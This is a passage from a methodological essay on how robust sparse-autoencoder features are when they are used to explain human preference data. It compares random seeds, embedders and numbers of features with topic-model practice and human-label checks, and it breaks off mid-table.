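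The unstable features were more often about spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" occurs in 39% of their machine-written descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but descriptions could still score well. Retraining the SAE with a new seed can reveal a problem that doesn't show up in description scores. The problem didn't show up in those scores in the study by Heap and colleagues either.

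An SAE's settings can affect feature stability more than its type does. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on a smaller Pythia model with three seeds. With 64 features active per token, about 64% of the features had a match in both other runs, but with 256 active, only 3% did. Many features in the SAEs with 256 active had stopped activating altogether, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable.

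Lim and colleagues could also predict from a single run which features would reappear under a new seed, with an AUC of 0.87. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction was to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Surprisingly, features with closer neighbours reappeared more often. Predicting from one run could save a lot of computation for a large SAE, but in WIMHF ten neighbours would be a third of all the features, and retraining takes little compute.

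### Different axes in the same plane

A feature can fail to come back even though the new SAE represents the same information. Suppose the responses in a preference dataset differ in how formal and how warm they are, and that two seeds give these features:

| Run | Description | Direction (formality, warmth) | Activation on one pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seed 1 | more formal | (1, 0) | 2.00 |
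| Seed 1 | warmer | (0, 1) | 1.00 |
| Seed 2 | formal and warm | (0.71, 0.71) | 2.12 |
| Seed 2 | formal but cool | (0.71, −0.71) | 0.71 |

In this pair, response A is 2 units more formal and 1 unit warmer than response B. Seed 1 rebuilds the difference as 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (2, 1). Seed 2 rebuilds it as 2.12 × (0.71, 0.71) + 0.71 × (0.71, −0.71), which is the same apart from rounding. The two runs use different axes in the same plane. If most pairs differ in both qualities, both runs need two active features per pair, and the training loss does not favour either. If most pairs differed in only one quality, seed 1 would need one active feature where seed 2 needs two, so the limit on active features would favour seed 1.

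If a new seed replaces two features with their sum and difference, a regression on them makes the same predictions, but a reader could draw different conclusions from the coefficients. Suppose raters reward warmth and don't care about formality. A regression on seed 1's features gives a coefficient of 0 for "more formal" and 1 for "warmer". On seed 2's features, it gives 0.71 for "formal and warm" and −0.71 for "formal but cool". Someone who saw only seed 2's coefficients would have to combine them to discover that formality makes no difference.

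The usual cut-off of 0.7 would not detect this change, because each feature in one run has an absolute cosine of 0.71 with both features in the other. With four qualities instead of two, the absolute cosines can all be as low as 0.5, so no feature would count as shared.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this mechanism could produce unstable features. They generated artificial data from 100 known directions, 80 of them spread over a 32-dimensional space and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds nearly always found the 80. Features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs recovered the plane containing those directions.

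The evidence for real features is less direct. The unstable features of GPT-2 occupy fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and directions that summarise them well in one run also summarise them well in another. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one SAE worked almost as well on other SAEs. However, the region the unstable features share has an effective dimension about 60% that of the whole space, and any two regions that large would overlap considerably by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that some unstable features may have a different cause.

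Jedryszek and Crook looked for the same effect in their protein model and didn't find it. Five features that tracked known functional sites, such as places where a protein binds zinc, had a subspace stability of 0.13, compared with 0.36 for features that tracked single amino acids. Five features are weak evidence, but they are a reason not to assume that every missing feature is still represented along different axes.

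### WIMHF's comparison of two seeds

Movva and colleagues checked WIMHF's stability by training two SAEs on HH-RLHF with different seeds. They matched each feature in one run to the feature in the other whose description had the most similar embedding. They show five matched pairs and report that a randomly chosen feature generally has a very similar counterpart. They take this result, along with a similar check using a second embedder, as evidence that the features are not artifacts of the seed or the embedder.

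The matched descriptions are similar. For example, "refuses to provide insulting or harmful content" in one run corresponds to "refuses to provide harmful, offensive, or policy-violating content" in the other. Either run would probably give a reader much the same general idea of how responses in HH-RLHF differ. The check does not show how many of the 32 features appeared in both runs, or whether they are active on the same response pairs.

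One problem is that the five examples cover only two themes. Three are about avoiding the request or answering it with questions, and two are about refusing to help with something harmful. The feature "Does not straightforwardly answer or provide concrete advice" is matched with one about withholding substantive answers, but it would fit almost as well with another feature on the second list, "does not directly address the request". When a dataset has many features about evasion, any new feature about evasion will closely match an existing one. Without one-to-one matching, a feature that exists in only one run can also go unnoticed, like the missing health topic in the example with two sport topics.

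The examples also need a chance level for comparison, such as the similarity between each feature's description and the closest other description *in the same run*. If matches between runs are no closer than that, they show only that the dataset has a few dominant themes.

Movva and colleagues also don't report how many features went unmatched or explain how they chose the five pairs. Even if they drew the pairs at random and all five are genuine matches, a true match rate of only 55% would produce five matches out of five about one time in twenty ($0.55^5\approx 0.05$).

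Finally, different features can have similar descriptions. WIMHF's descriptions have an average fidelity of 0.33. Suppose two features from different runs receive the same description, each with a fidelity of 0.33 on the same pairs of responses. If the features share only the described concept, the correlation between their activations is 0.33 × 0.33 ≈ 0.11. But the correlation could also be close to 1, so the activations must be compared directly to determine whether the features match.

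Some evidence suggests that descriptions are a reasonable guide to whether two features match. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, matched features between two SAEs on Pythia 160M and asked a language model to rate the similarity of their descriptions from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 and at most 4.1 for less similar pairs. But those SAEs had 16,384 features covering all kinds of text, so two unrelated features would rarely have similar descriptions, whereas on HH-RLHF they easily could.

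Lim and colleagues included two of the missing checks in their study. To measure how well features match by chance, they randomly rotated one SAE's directions, which keeps their arrangement but destroys any real correspondence. No feature then had a match above 0.7. They also compared activations and found that the median correlation was 0.90 for matched features and at most 0.03 for second-best matches.

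The same checks would be easy for WIMHF, because its SAE has fewer than 100,000 weights in its two main matrices and the embeddings can be reused. A researcher could train the SAE with five seeds, run all five versions on the same 10,000 held-out pairs, and match features one to one between runs by the absolute correlation of their activations. Each description could then be printed with the number of other runs, out of four, that contained the feature.

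### From thousands of features to 32

Llama's figure of 30% is not a reliable estimate of how many WIMHF features are stable, and some differences between the two cases suggest that WIMHF's share is higher. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between seeds when an SAE had fewer features or fewer active at once. Frequent features also tend to be more stable. In the SAEs Song and colleagues trained, the average cosine between matched features rose from 0.51 for the rarest to 0.96 for the most frequent. The average WIMHF feature is active on about one pair in eight, far more often than GPT-2's features.

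WIMHF's nested loss may help too, because the first eight features must rebuild the embedding difference without the rest. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Sophie Wang and colleagues made features more consistent by using a stronger version of this idea, in which longer and longer lists of features must each rebuild the data.

Other differences are reasons to expect WIMHF's features to be less stable across seeds. Thirty-two features are probably too few for all the ways in which responses differ, as when a topic model has two topics for three subjects. In a simulation by Song and colleagues with 800 true features and an SAE of only 80, the average cosine between matched features from different runs was 0.60. It was about 0.97 in another simulation, where the SAE had as many features as the data. WIMHF also has far less data. The two LMArena releases it uses contain about 240,000 comparisons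 before filtering, while most of the SAEs above were trained on at least 500 million tokens. Its signed activations may reduce stability further, since they allow more ways of rotating the axes.

Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept the training data in the same order for every seed. Lim and colleagues think this makes features easier to match. If a new run of WIMHF also shuffles the data, its features could therefore match those from the first run less closely.

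The closest measurements on text embeddings come from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They embedded 90 million texts with two large embedders and trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on the embeddings. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in each of the five larger SAEs, with a cosine of at least 0.7. When they compared activations instead, 60% matched for one embedder and 66% for the other. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, while principal components from different collections mostly shared none.

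The SAEs compared differed in size and data, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the seed. But a larger SAE almost certainly starts from different weights too, so a feature that reappears in it has survived more than a change of seed. This is good evidence that a large set of the features SAEs learn from embeddings can be stable, at least when the SAEs have thousands of features and are trained on a huge collection of texts.

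Peng, Kleinberg and Garg explain the result with a theory in which embeddings are sums of "atomic" features, each standing for one concept. They prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE with $m$ features recovers every atomic feature $i$ for which

$$p_i\ \ge\ C\,T(m)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of texts in which feature $i$ is active, $T(m)$ is the sum of these shares over features beyond the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant. Smaller SAEs therefore learn the most common concepts, and larger SAEs add rarer ones.

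With 32 features, this guarantee is probably empty. Suppose two responses differ in four concepts on average, and half of those differences involve concepts outside the 32 most common. Then $T(32)=2$. No share can exceed 1, so even with $C=1$ the theorem doesn't guarantee that any concept will be recovered.

In their account, an SAE that is too small learns mixtures of atomic features that tend to occur together. In an SAE with 4,096 features, one responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers film and toy franchise. An SAE with 32 features should contain many such mixtures. These could still be stable, like the topic that merged athletics and tennis. A good result on the seed check therefore wouldn't show that WIMHF had found separate concepts.

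### True features or useful decompositions

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a model's activations, not a universal list of the features the model uses. If two equally good runs give different lists, at most one can be the complete list of true features, and we usually can't tell which.

This is a strong argument against treating a single run as complete, but a much weaker one against any particular feature. Song and colleagues also simulated an SAE with twice as many features as the true number. The learned features matched the true ones with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, while two runs matched each other at only 0.77. Each run had found good approximations of the true features but learned different extra ones, so a list that changes between runs can still contain mostly true features.

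Song and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't accept instability as inevitable. With TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M, they reached an average cosine of 0.80 between matched features, after choosing the settings that gave the most consistent features. This isn't directly comparable with the 30% or 42% shared, because those figures count features above a cut-off. If 70% of the features matched at 0.97 and the rest at 0.40, the average would also be 0.80. Better training may raise Song and colleagues' average further. In *Aligned Training* (2026), tying each feature's encoder weights more closely to its decoder direction significantly improved consistency across seeds.

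Peng, Kleinberg and Garg offer a more ambitious defence. They argue that different SAEs contain different parts of one true set of features. The feature matches they found across sizes and datasets support this for common features, but the matches could also reflect tendencies shared by all SAEs.

Someone who believes the stable features are the true ones can make claims about the dataset's structure, such as which separate qualities raters respond to. Those claims need features that recur across seeds and evidence that the features aren't stable mixtures. A claim that raters *don't* care about something needs more evidence, because a missing feature may have failed to appear only in that run.

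On the other view, any run that works is good enough. In the example of formality and warmth, the features from the two seeds predict votes equally well. Movva and colleagues made a reward model safer by reversing votes on refusals, and it would be no less safe if another seed had split refusals into two features. Researchers can also take a hypothesis from a run and test it without the SAE, by having a judge label new pairs for the described concept. But even on this view, they can't treat the list of features as an inventory of the concepts in the dataset, because the number of features, their ranking by effect and which concepts are missing could all change with the seed.

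WIMHF relies on both views. It treats the descriptions as a starting point, which fits the second view. But it also uses the lists to compare what different datasets can measure, which requires the lists to be fairly complete. Its broad contrast between style in PRISM and content in Community Alignment may well survive a new seed even if many individual features change.

The two views also suggest different ways of combining runs. A researcher making claims about structure would keep the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues did this by pooling features from several SAEs, starting a new SAE from the most stable ones and training it briefly. The new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. A researcher looking for new hypotheses would do better to keep the features from every run, since each run misses some interpretable ones.

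Stability is still useful for deciding what to examine first. In Jedryszek and Crook's protein model, 9 of the 17 stable features passed the intrusion test, compared with 8 of the 124 unstable ones. But a strict stability filter would have removed four of the five features that both passed the test and tracked functional sites, which were among the most interesting finds. On LMArena, the feature about ignoring an instruction to answer in one word is active on only 1% of pairs, so a run with a new seed could easily miss it. If it appeared in one run out of five, it would be sensible to collect prompts that ask for one-word answers and check how people voted.

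## Effects of the embedding model, the algorithm and the number of features

The choice of random seed is arbitrary, but careful researchers may have reasons to choose other settings differently. LDA users made many of these choices during preprocessing, the cleaning of texts before a program counts their words. Blei and colleagues removed a standard list of very common words and every word that occurred only once. Other researchers also remove punctuation or numbers, convert capitals to lower case, reduce words to their stems, or add two-word phrases. Seven yes-or-no choices like these give 128 versions of the same collection.

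Preprocessing choices affect what a topic can be about. A widely used stemming program reduces both "community" and "communism" to "commun", so a topic model of political speeches that uses it treats them as one word. Denny and Spirling (2018), in *Text Preprocessing For Unsupervised Learning*, found that preprocessing had "profound effects on the results of real models for real data". They argued that theory is usually too vague to settle the choices, and that advice from supervised learning doesn't necessarily help. A researcher with labels can keep the preprocessing that predicts them best, but a topic model has no labels. They released software that measures how much the findings vary between versions of the preprocessing, rather than recommending one version.

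### From preprocessing to the embedder

An embedder takes raw text, so a researcher who uses one can skip most preprocessing. The embedder's developers have instead made many of the decisions about how to represent the text, when they chose the training texts and which kinds of similarity to reward. WIMHF relies on the decisions built into one model, text-embedding-3-small.

Two results support accepting the tradeoff. In *Pre-training is a Hot Topic* (2020), adding embeddings from a pretrained language model to a neural topic model significantly improved its topics. In *Is Neural Topic Modelling Better than Clustering?* (2022), simply clustering good sentence embeddings consistently gave better coherence and diversity scores than LDA or neural topic models.

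The choice among reasonably good embedders hardly affects these scores. In *A comparative study of transformer-based embeddings for topic coherence*, Ding, Rapaka and colleagues (2026) ran BERTopic with seven embedders, ranging from 22 million to 13 billion parameters, on up to 11 collections, including news, product reviews and medical abstracts. On the nine collections where they tested all seven, the average $C_v$ was 0.635 for the smallest embedder and 0.636 for the largest. The best and worst embedders differed by at most 0.035 on any collection, while scores on different collections ranged from about 0.5 to 0.85.

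In *BERTopic* (2022), Grootendorst had already found similar stability across several sentence embedders, with some exceptions. Doc2Vec, an older embedder, did badly on Donald Trump's tweets. Top2Vec's scores fell on every dataset when it used newer embeddings instead of Doc2Vec's, probably because it relies on words and documents being in the same embedding space.

The way an embedder combines its internal vectors into one vector per text can also matter. *Enhancing BERTopic with Intermediate Layer Representations* (2025) varied this step and always found a setting that beat BERTopic's default. On a United Nations collection, the best coherence, 0.07, came from averaging the vectors of all the words at the model's embedding layer. The worst, −0.038, came from using only the vector of the marker that opens each text, at the same layer. A word's vector at that layer doesn't yet depend on the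 words around it, so the marker should have the same vector in every text and provide no basis for clustering.

Apart from such failures, scores vary little between embedders, which suggests that the choice of embedder has little effect on topic quality. But embedders with similar scores can still produce different topics, as reruns can. On film reviews, Ding and colleagues' seven embedders all scored between 0.625 and 0.638. One embedder could group the reviews by genre, giving lists like "ghost, vampire, haunted", and another by opinion, giving lists like "boring, awful, waste". Both kinds of list are coherent, but they would lead a reader to quite different conclusions about what the collection contains.

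### What an embedder can hide

WIMHF can find only the differences between responses that its embedder represents. In *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?*, Freyaldenhoven (2026) works out exactly what embeddings preserve in the simple case where documents are mixtures of $K$ topics, as LDA assumes.

The derivation starts from how often two words occur in the same document compared with how often they would by chance, which is the ratio inside PMI. If the collection has $K$ topics, vectors with only $K-1$ numbers per word are enough to reproduce all of these ratios exactly. The squared distance between the vectors of words $v$ and $u$ is then

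$$\|\beta_v-\beta_u\|^2=(b_v-b_u)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,(b_v-b_u)$$

Here $b_v$ lists the probability of word $v$ in each topic, divided by the word's overall probability. $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the topic shares, which measures how much each share varies between documents and whether the shares vary together.

The toy collection about football and politics has two topics, so one number per word is enough. The number is +0.79 for "goal", "match" and "team", and −0.79 for "vote", "election" and "party". Averaging these numbers over the words in each document gives +0.79, −0.79, −0.40 and +0.40, which correspond exactly to the sport shares of 1.00, 0.00, 0.25 and 0.75. Freyaldenhoven proves more generally that a document's embedding, the average of its word vectors, determines its topic mixture.

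The formula also shows what these embeddings lose. "Match" and "team" have identical vectors, so no method that starts from the vectors can separate texts about matches from texts about teams. A topic with the same share in every document contributes nothing to any distance, because its entries in $\Sigma$ are zero. Averaging also discards word order, so "the first drug is safe but the second is not" and "the second drug is safe but the first is not" get the same embedding, even though they make opposite claims about which drug is safe.

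Freyaldenhoven's results apply to word vectors built from co-occurrence ratios and, with some distortion, to Word2Vec vectors. WIMHF's embedder is a more complex network that accounts for word order, so it can give the two sentences about drugs different vectors. These vectors may still be very close together, since the sentences are about the same subject and have nearly the same wording.

This makes it plausible that embeddings represent correctness poorly, as Movva and colleagues assumed when they removed questions with objectively correct answers. Removing those questions can't solve the problem entirely, because advice about a diet or a trip can also contain errors. If raters notice the errors but the embeddings don't represent them, the regression may attribute their effect on ratings to some other feature.

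Suppose raters care only about correctness, and when exactly one response is correct, they choose it 80% of the time. Suppose the correct response is also the more detailed one in 70% of those pairs. The more detailed response then wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the time, and the less detailed one wins 38%. A feature described as "gives specific details" would appear to raise the win rate by 24 percentage points, even though no rater cares about detail. Freyaldenhoven makes the corresponding point about using embeddings as statistical controls. Controlling for the embedding is equivalent to controlling for the topic mixture, which is sufficient only if the mixture captures whatever distorts the comparison.

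A researcher can test whether the embeddings miss a particular concept. If the concept is correctness, for example, the researcher could collect questions with known answers, write a correct and an incorrect response to each in the same style and length, and fit a regression that predicts which response is correct from the difference between their embeddings. If the regression can't identify the correct responses to new questions, WIMHF's features probably can't either. This test can't find gaps the researcher hasn't thought to check.

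An embedder can also represent a concept too strongly. The SAE's training loss is a squared error, so a concept's weight in it depends on how often the concept occurs and how far it moves the embedding difference. Suppose legal vocabulary changes the embedding difference by 1.0 in 10% of pairs, and politeness changes it by 0.3 in 40% of pairs. Their average contributions to the squared length are 0.1 × 1.0² = 0.10 and 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.036. If the SAE can learn only one of them, learning legal vocabulary reduces the error more, even if politeness determines most of the votes. If another embedder represents politeness twice as strongly, politeness contributes 0.144 and the order reverses.

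### WIMHF's comparison of two embedders

Movva and colleagues reran WIMHF on HH-RLHF with an open embedder based on the language model ModernBERT. They matched each original feature to the new feature with the most similar description, as in their seed check, and again show five pairs. They conclude that any strong embedder would give similar features.

Four of the five pairs support this reasonably well. For example, a feature about references to "physical harm, punishment, or death" matches one about harming others or causing them suffering. In the fifth pair, the original feature concerns responses that don't give instructions "for carrying out the requested harmful or rude action". Its match is "responds briefly without providing specific, detailed information or concrete suggestions", which doesn't mention harm.

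The missing words could reverse the conclusion. In the original run, HH-RLHF's raters disliked responses that went along with violent or illegal requests and responses that deflected instead of answering directly. Each was associated with a win rate 14 percentage points lower. Withholding harmful instructions is therefore probably an advantage, even though giving too little information in general is probably a disadvantage. A developer who saw only the second description might train a model to give more detail, even in response to harmful requests.

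Harm has not vanished from the second run, since two of its other features mention it. The two features in the mismatched pair might even be nearly identical. A different sample of pairs could have led GPT-5 to emphasise brevity. Or the new embedder might really have led to a broader feature that covers short answers of every kind. The descriptions can't distinguish these explanations, but the activations can. Here are invented activations for eight pairs of responses:

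| Feature | Four harmful requests | Four harmless requests | Correlation with the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original feature | 2, −2, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| New feature, if only the wording changed | 2, −1, 1, −2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.90 |
| New feature, if it covers all brief answers | 1, −1, 0, 0 | 2, −2, 1, −1 | 0.37 |

In the first case, rewriting the description would be enough. In the second, the embedder has changed what the feature measures, and therefore its estimated effect on the win rate.

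Activations are also the only numbers that researchers can compare directly when the embedding models differ. If only the seed changes, they can compare the directions of two features, because both SAEs work in the same embedding space. An angle between directions in two different embedding spaces has no meaning. But every SAE feature has an activation on each pair of responses, so researchers can correlate activations as they would between seeds, whatever the embedding models or the number of features.

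One could also compare the embedders before training any SAE. Stine and Deitrick argue that when a collection has no single correct interpretation, a model's particular slant can be seen only by comparing it with other models. They count two representations as equivalent for a set of texts if the distances between the texts are the same in both. For WIMHF, one could compute the distances among 1,000 response differences under each embedder and check how well the two sets agree. Low agreement would be a reason to expect different features from the two embedders.

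Even when runs with two different embedders produce perfectly matching features, both may miss the same concept, because most embedders are trained on similar texts and for similar purposes, mainly to place related texts close together. If both embedders don't capture whether a text is correct, neither run will produce a feature for correctness, and their features will still match closely.

### How many features to use

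Almost every method requires choosing the number of categories, and topic modellers never agreed on how to do it. Predictive accuracy tends to favour models with many topics, which Chang and colleagues found harder for people to interpret. Other researchers used coherence or stability, but these measures don't reliably agree. Magsarjav and colleagues fitted LDA with between 5 and 20 topics to simulated collections that had exactly 10. Stability generally gave a signal near 10, although the signal's strength depended on the kind of topic and the similarity measure. NPMI, a coherence measure, also pointed to about 10 when the topics had separate vocabularies, but it generally favoured fewer when they overlapped. On 20 Newsgroups, the stability of the top words was highest near the 20 labelled categories, while NPMI and the stability of the full word distributions showed different patterns.

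The number of topics chosen by a formal statistical test can also be hard to use. Tests that Grossetti helped develop for LDA found that 92 topics best described the inaugural addresses of US presidents. There have been only about 60 such addresses, so a historian would have more topics than speeches to read.

Another approach is to make the number of topics matter less. *Rethinking LDA* (Wallach, Mimno and McCallum, 2009) recommended letting some topics be much more common than others across a collection, instead of assuming that all are equally common. This made the results substantially less sensitive to the number of topics. A model with more topics than it needs can then leave the extra ones small, so it has less need to split the large ones.

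For WIMHF, Movva and colleagues tried 16, 32, 64 and 128 features. They counted the features that passed the fidelity check and weren't redundant, meaning that they differed in meaning from the others. The counts in the third column follow from the percentages:

| Features in the SAE | Share that pass and aren't redundant, seven datasets | Average number per dataset | Non-redundant features on Community Alignment |
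| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 39.3% | 12.6 | 24 |
| 128 | 29.2% | 37.4 | 72 |

The smaller SAE does better by percentage, but the larger one finds about three times as much. Movva and colleagues chose 32 features to balance coverage and interpretability, which they call "a judgment call". The percentage may fall partly because the Bonferroni correction is stricter with 128 features, requiring a correlation of about 0.20 instead of 0.18.

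They also found that more features didn't improve the prediction of votes, and took this as confirmation that the extra features were largely redundant. But a feature can be distinct from all the others and still add little to prediction because it rarely applies. If a feature applied to 1% of pairs and raised accuracy on them from 50% to 100%, overall accuracy would rise by only half a percentage point. A feature can also describe a real difference between responses that raters don't care about. For both reasons, the 48 additional non-redundant features on Community Alignment are worth examining.

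A larger SAE doesn't simply add features to the end of the smaller one's list, however. It may replace a broad feature with several narrower ones, which is known as feature splitting. In a larger SAE, the LMArena feature "refuses user's request" (16% of pairs, −31 points) might become two features, such as these invented ones:

| Feature | Share of pairs | Effect on win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
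| refuses a sexual or violent request | 6% | −45 points |
| declines to give an opinion or a prediction | 10% | −22 points |

The weighted average is still −31, but the lists could lead to different fixes. Someone who sees only the broad feature might conclude that raters dislike refusals in general and make the model refuse less often. The split list shows that most of the negative effect comes from refusing requests the model probably should refuse.

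Splitting can also make the broad feature miss some of the cases its name describes. Each pair has only about four active features, so the SAE uses one feature for "refuses a violent request" instead of two for "refuses" and "violent". A feature named "refuses user's request" might then be inactive on the refusals that a narrower feature covers, and the share of pairs on which it is active would no longer measure how common refusals are. WIMHF's nested loss should reduce this problem for the first eight features.

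The number of features needed also depends on the range of the data. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used 128 features for 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Fewer than 64 covered most posts at any one time, but the features that covered three-quarters of the posts in January 2023 differed from those that did so in November 2025. A smaller SAE might have merged short-lived subjects into other features. The larger list also required more editing. Dai and colleagues set aside 42 features, including nine that were too generic, such as one for posts that begin with the word "ChatGPT", and 28 about images, video or product releases.

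### Sparse autoencoders, clusters and principal components

Which algorithm scores best can depend on the score used. *Evaluating BERTopic on Open-Ended Data* (2025) compared methods on about 24,000 short accounts of daily life in Belgian Dutch. LDA beat BERTopic on $C_v$, by 0.54 to 0.34, but BERTopic beat LDA on three other coherence scores. Dai and colleagues asked whether other algorithms would have found the same concepts, which is a more useful question.

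They also used k-means and PCA to extract 128 features each from the same posts and embeddings. K-means sorts the embeddings into 128 clusters, and a post's activation for a cluster depends on how close its embedding is to the cluster's centre. For PCA, they took 64 principal components and treated the two ends of each as separate features. They then compared each set with the SAE's features.

1. Compute the similarity between the activations of every SAE feature and every feature from the other method, across all the posts.
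2. Shuffle the activations among the posts, match the features again and record the similarities. Repeating this shows how high the similarities of matched features get by chance.
3. Link every pair of features whose real similarity is above a threshold set from the shuffled data.
4. Sort the links. Two features linked only to each other are a match. If one SAE feature has links to several features of the other method, it has split, and if several SAE features have links to one, they have merged.

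If several features on each side are linked together, the Hungarian method picks the main matches and the remaining links count as splits or merges. The results were:

| Other method | One-to-one matches | SAE features in splits or merges | Other method's features in splits or merges | Found only by the SAE | Found only by the other method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K-means | 83 | 39 | 35 | 6 | 10 |
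| PCA | 76 | 42 | 44 | 10 | 8 |

About 95% of the SAE's features have a counterpart among the clusters, and 92% have one among the principal components. All three methods found the features that mattered most to the study, such as using ChatGPT for therapy. Dai and colleagues conclude that their findings reflect stable structure in the data and don't depend on the SAE.

This is convincing for the main themes, and the procedure avoids several weaknesses of WIMHF's checks by comparing activations instead of descriptions, estimating what would happen by chance, and accounting for every feature. Recording splits and merges is also more informative than forcing each feature to have one partner. But about a third of the SAE's features divide the posts differently from the other method's, which would matter for counting the posts on a particular subject.

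A match may also be loose. With so many posts, similarities between shuffled features vary very little, so even a slight real resemblance can pass the threshold. This helps explain how 76 PCA features can match SAE features even though Movva and colleagues found principal components hard to describe. A component that mixes therapy with two other subjects would still resemble the SAE's therapy feature more than expected by chance. The distribution of similarities between matched features would show how many matches are close.

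Dai and colleagues attribute the few features without a counterpart to the randomness of the methods. Training a second SAE from a new seed and comparing it with the first would test this. If the two SAEs also left six to ten features unmatched, the choice of algorithm would matter no more than the seed. If all their features matched, the features left unmatched between the methods would reflect real differences between those methods.

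All three methods also used the same embeddings, so their agreement doesn't test the effect of the embedder. Likewise, WIMHF's check on two embedders doesn't test the effect of the algorithm. A fuller test for WIMHF would vary the embedder, the SAE size and the random seed. Three embedders, two sizes and five seeds give 30 SAEs per dataset, all of them small, and most of the added computation would come from embedding the responses twice more. Only the features on the published list need descriptions. For each of them, the researcher could report how often a feature with closely correlated activations appears when only the seed, only the embedder or only the size changes. A feature that reappears with new seeds but not with either of the other embedders probably depends partly on the first embedder. One that disappears only in the larger SAEs has probably split into narrower features, which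 the researcher could read next.

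## Agreement with human categories and known answers

A feature can persist when the seed, embedder and SAE size change and still sort texts in a way that no reader would recognise. The researchers who generated documents from known LDA topics could compare their results with those topics. For real texts, the nearest substitutes are human-made categories and answers that a researcher has hidden in the data.

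### A topic model as one more coder

In content analysis, researchers test a set of categories before relying on it, even if it reads well. Two or more people independently apply the categories to the same texts and measure how often they agree beyond chance. If they disagree too often, they rewrite the definitions and try again. Hoyle and colleagues argued in 2022 that topic models should meet the same standard because they also produce categories and apply them. They treated the model as another coder and asked whether it sorts documents the way people do.

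They took the largest topic in each document as its code and compared these codes with labels that people had already assigned. The comparison depends only on which documents end up together, so the topics don't need names. Suppose a model sorts ten labelled articles into two topics:

| | Sport | Politics | Health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topic 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Topic 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Purity is the share of documents that have the most common label in their topic, here (4 + 3)/10 = 0.7. A model could get perfect purity by giving every document its own topic, so Hoyle and colleagues also computed inverse purity, the share of documents that are in the most common topic for their label, here (4 + 3 + 2)/10 = 0.9. The harmonic mean of the two is 0.79.

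The adjusted Rand index (ARI) compares pairs of documents instead. The ten articles form 45 pairs, of which 20 share a topic, 13 share a label and 10 share both. If the topics had nothing to do with the labels, about 20 × 13/45 = 5.8 pairs would share both by chance. The index subtracts this number and divides by the largest possible gain:

$$\text{ARI}=\frac{10-5.8}{\frac{20+13}{2}-5.8}\approx 0.39$$

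Hoyle and colleagues used the bill summaries and Wikipedia articles from their stability experiment, which have 114 and 279 detailed labels. The averages over ten runs with 50 topics and the larger vocabulary were:

| Model | ARI, bills | Purity (harmonic mean), bills | ARI, Wikipedia | Purity (harmonic mean), Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LDA | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Contextualized Topic Model | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
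| D-VAE | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| SCHOLAR | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| SCHOLAR with knowledge distillation | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.43 |

LDA matched the human labels clearly better than the neural models on the bills and slightly better on Wikipedia. With 200 topics, however, a neural model had a slightly higher adjusted Rand index (ARI) on each collection. Fixing the settings at good values helped the neural models, but LDA still agreed better with the human labels in most combinations.

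None of these scores looks high, partly because the labels are much finer than the topics. If all 279 Wikipedia labels were equally common, a model with 50 topics that merged whole labels and never split one would score only about 0.30 on both measures. The actual ceiling is different because real labels vary in size, but the scores are still better for comparing models with the same number of topics than for judging a single model. Knowing how well two human coders agree on the same documents would help in interpreting the scores, but Hoyle and colleagues had no such figure. They also point out that Wikipedia's categories probably didn't come from content analysis.

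Neither measure applies directly to an SAE, which can give one text several features. One human label may also correspond to several features. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, address this in image models by matching groups of features to each annotated concept, which consistently worked better than one-to-one matching. They then change a single attribute of an image and check whether the matched features respond selectively and in the expected direction. The same check would be easy with text. A researcher could add a mention of sustainability to a response, leave the rest unchanged, and check whether the sustainability feature's activation changes.

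### Naming a category and applying it to new documents

Most collections have no human labels to compare with. *ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test in which judges create the category themselves.

1. The judge reads seven documents and 15 keywords from one topic and writes a name for the category.
2. The judge reads seven new documents, one at a time, and rates how well each fits the category, from 1 to 5. The new documents cover the whole range of topic shares, and one with almost no share always appears as a control.
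3. The judge ranks the new documents by how well they represent the category. An Amazon review of kitchen sponges helps to catch people who aren't paying attention.

If the topic is a usable category, judges should agree with one another about the new documents, and their ratings should rise with the model's topic shares. Hoyle and colleagues sample the seven documents in the first step from all those above a cut-off share, because the documents with the largest shares can suggest too narrow a name, such as "banning AR-15s" for a topic on gun control. WIMHF's descriptions could also be too narrow for this reason.

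They tested eight topics from each of three models on the bills and on Wikipedia, 48 topics in all. At least three people judged each topic, after screening. To find out whether the task itself made sense, they also built six reference clusters directly from Wikipedia's labels. The table shows the average agreement between people on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance:

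| Source of the topics | Rating, Wikipedia | Ranking, Wikipedia | Rating, bills | Ranking, bills |
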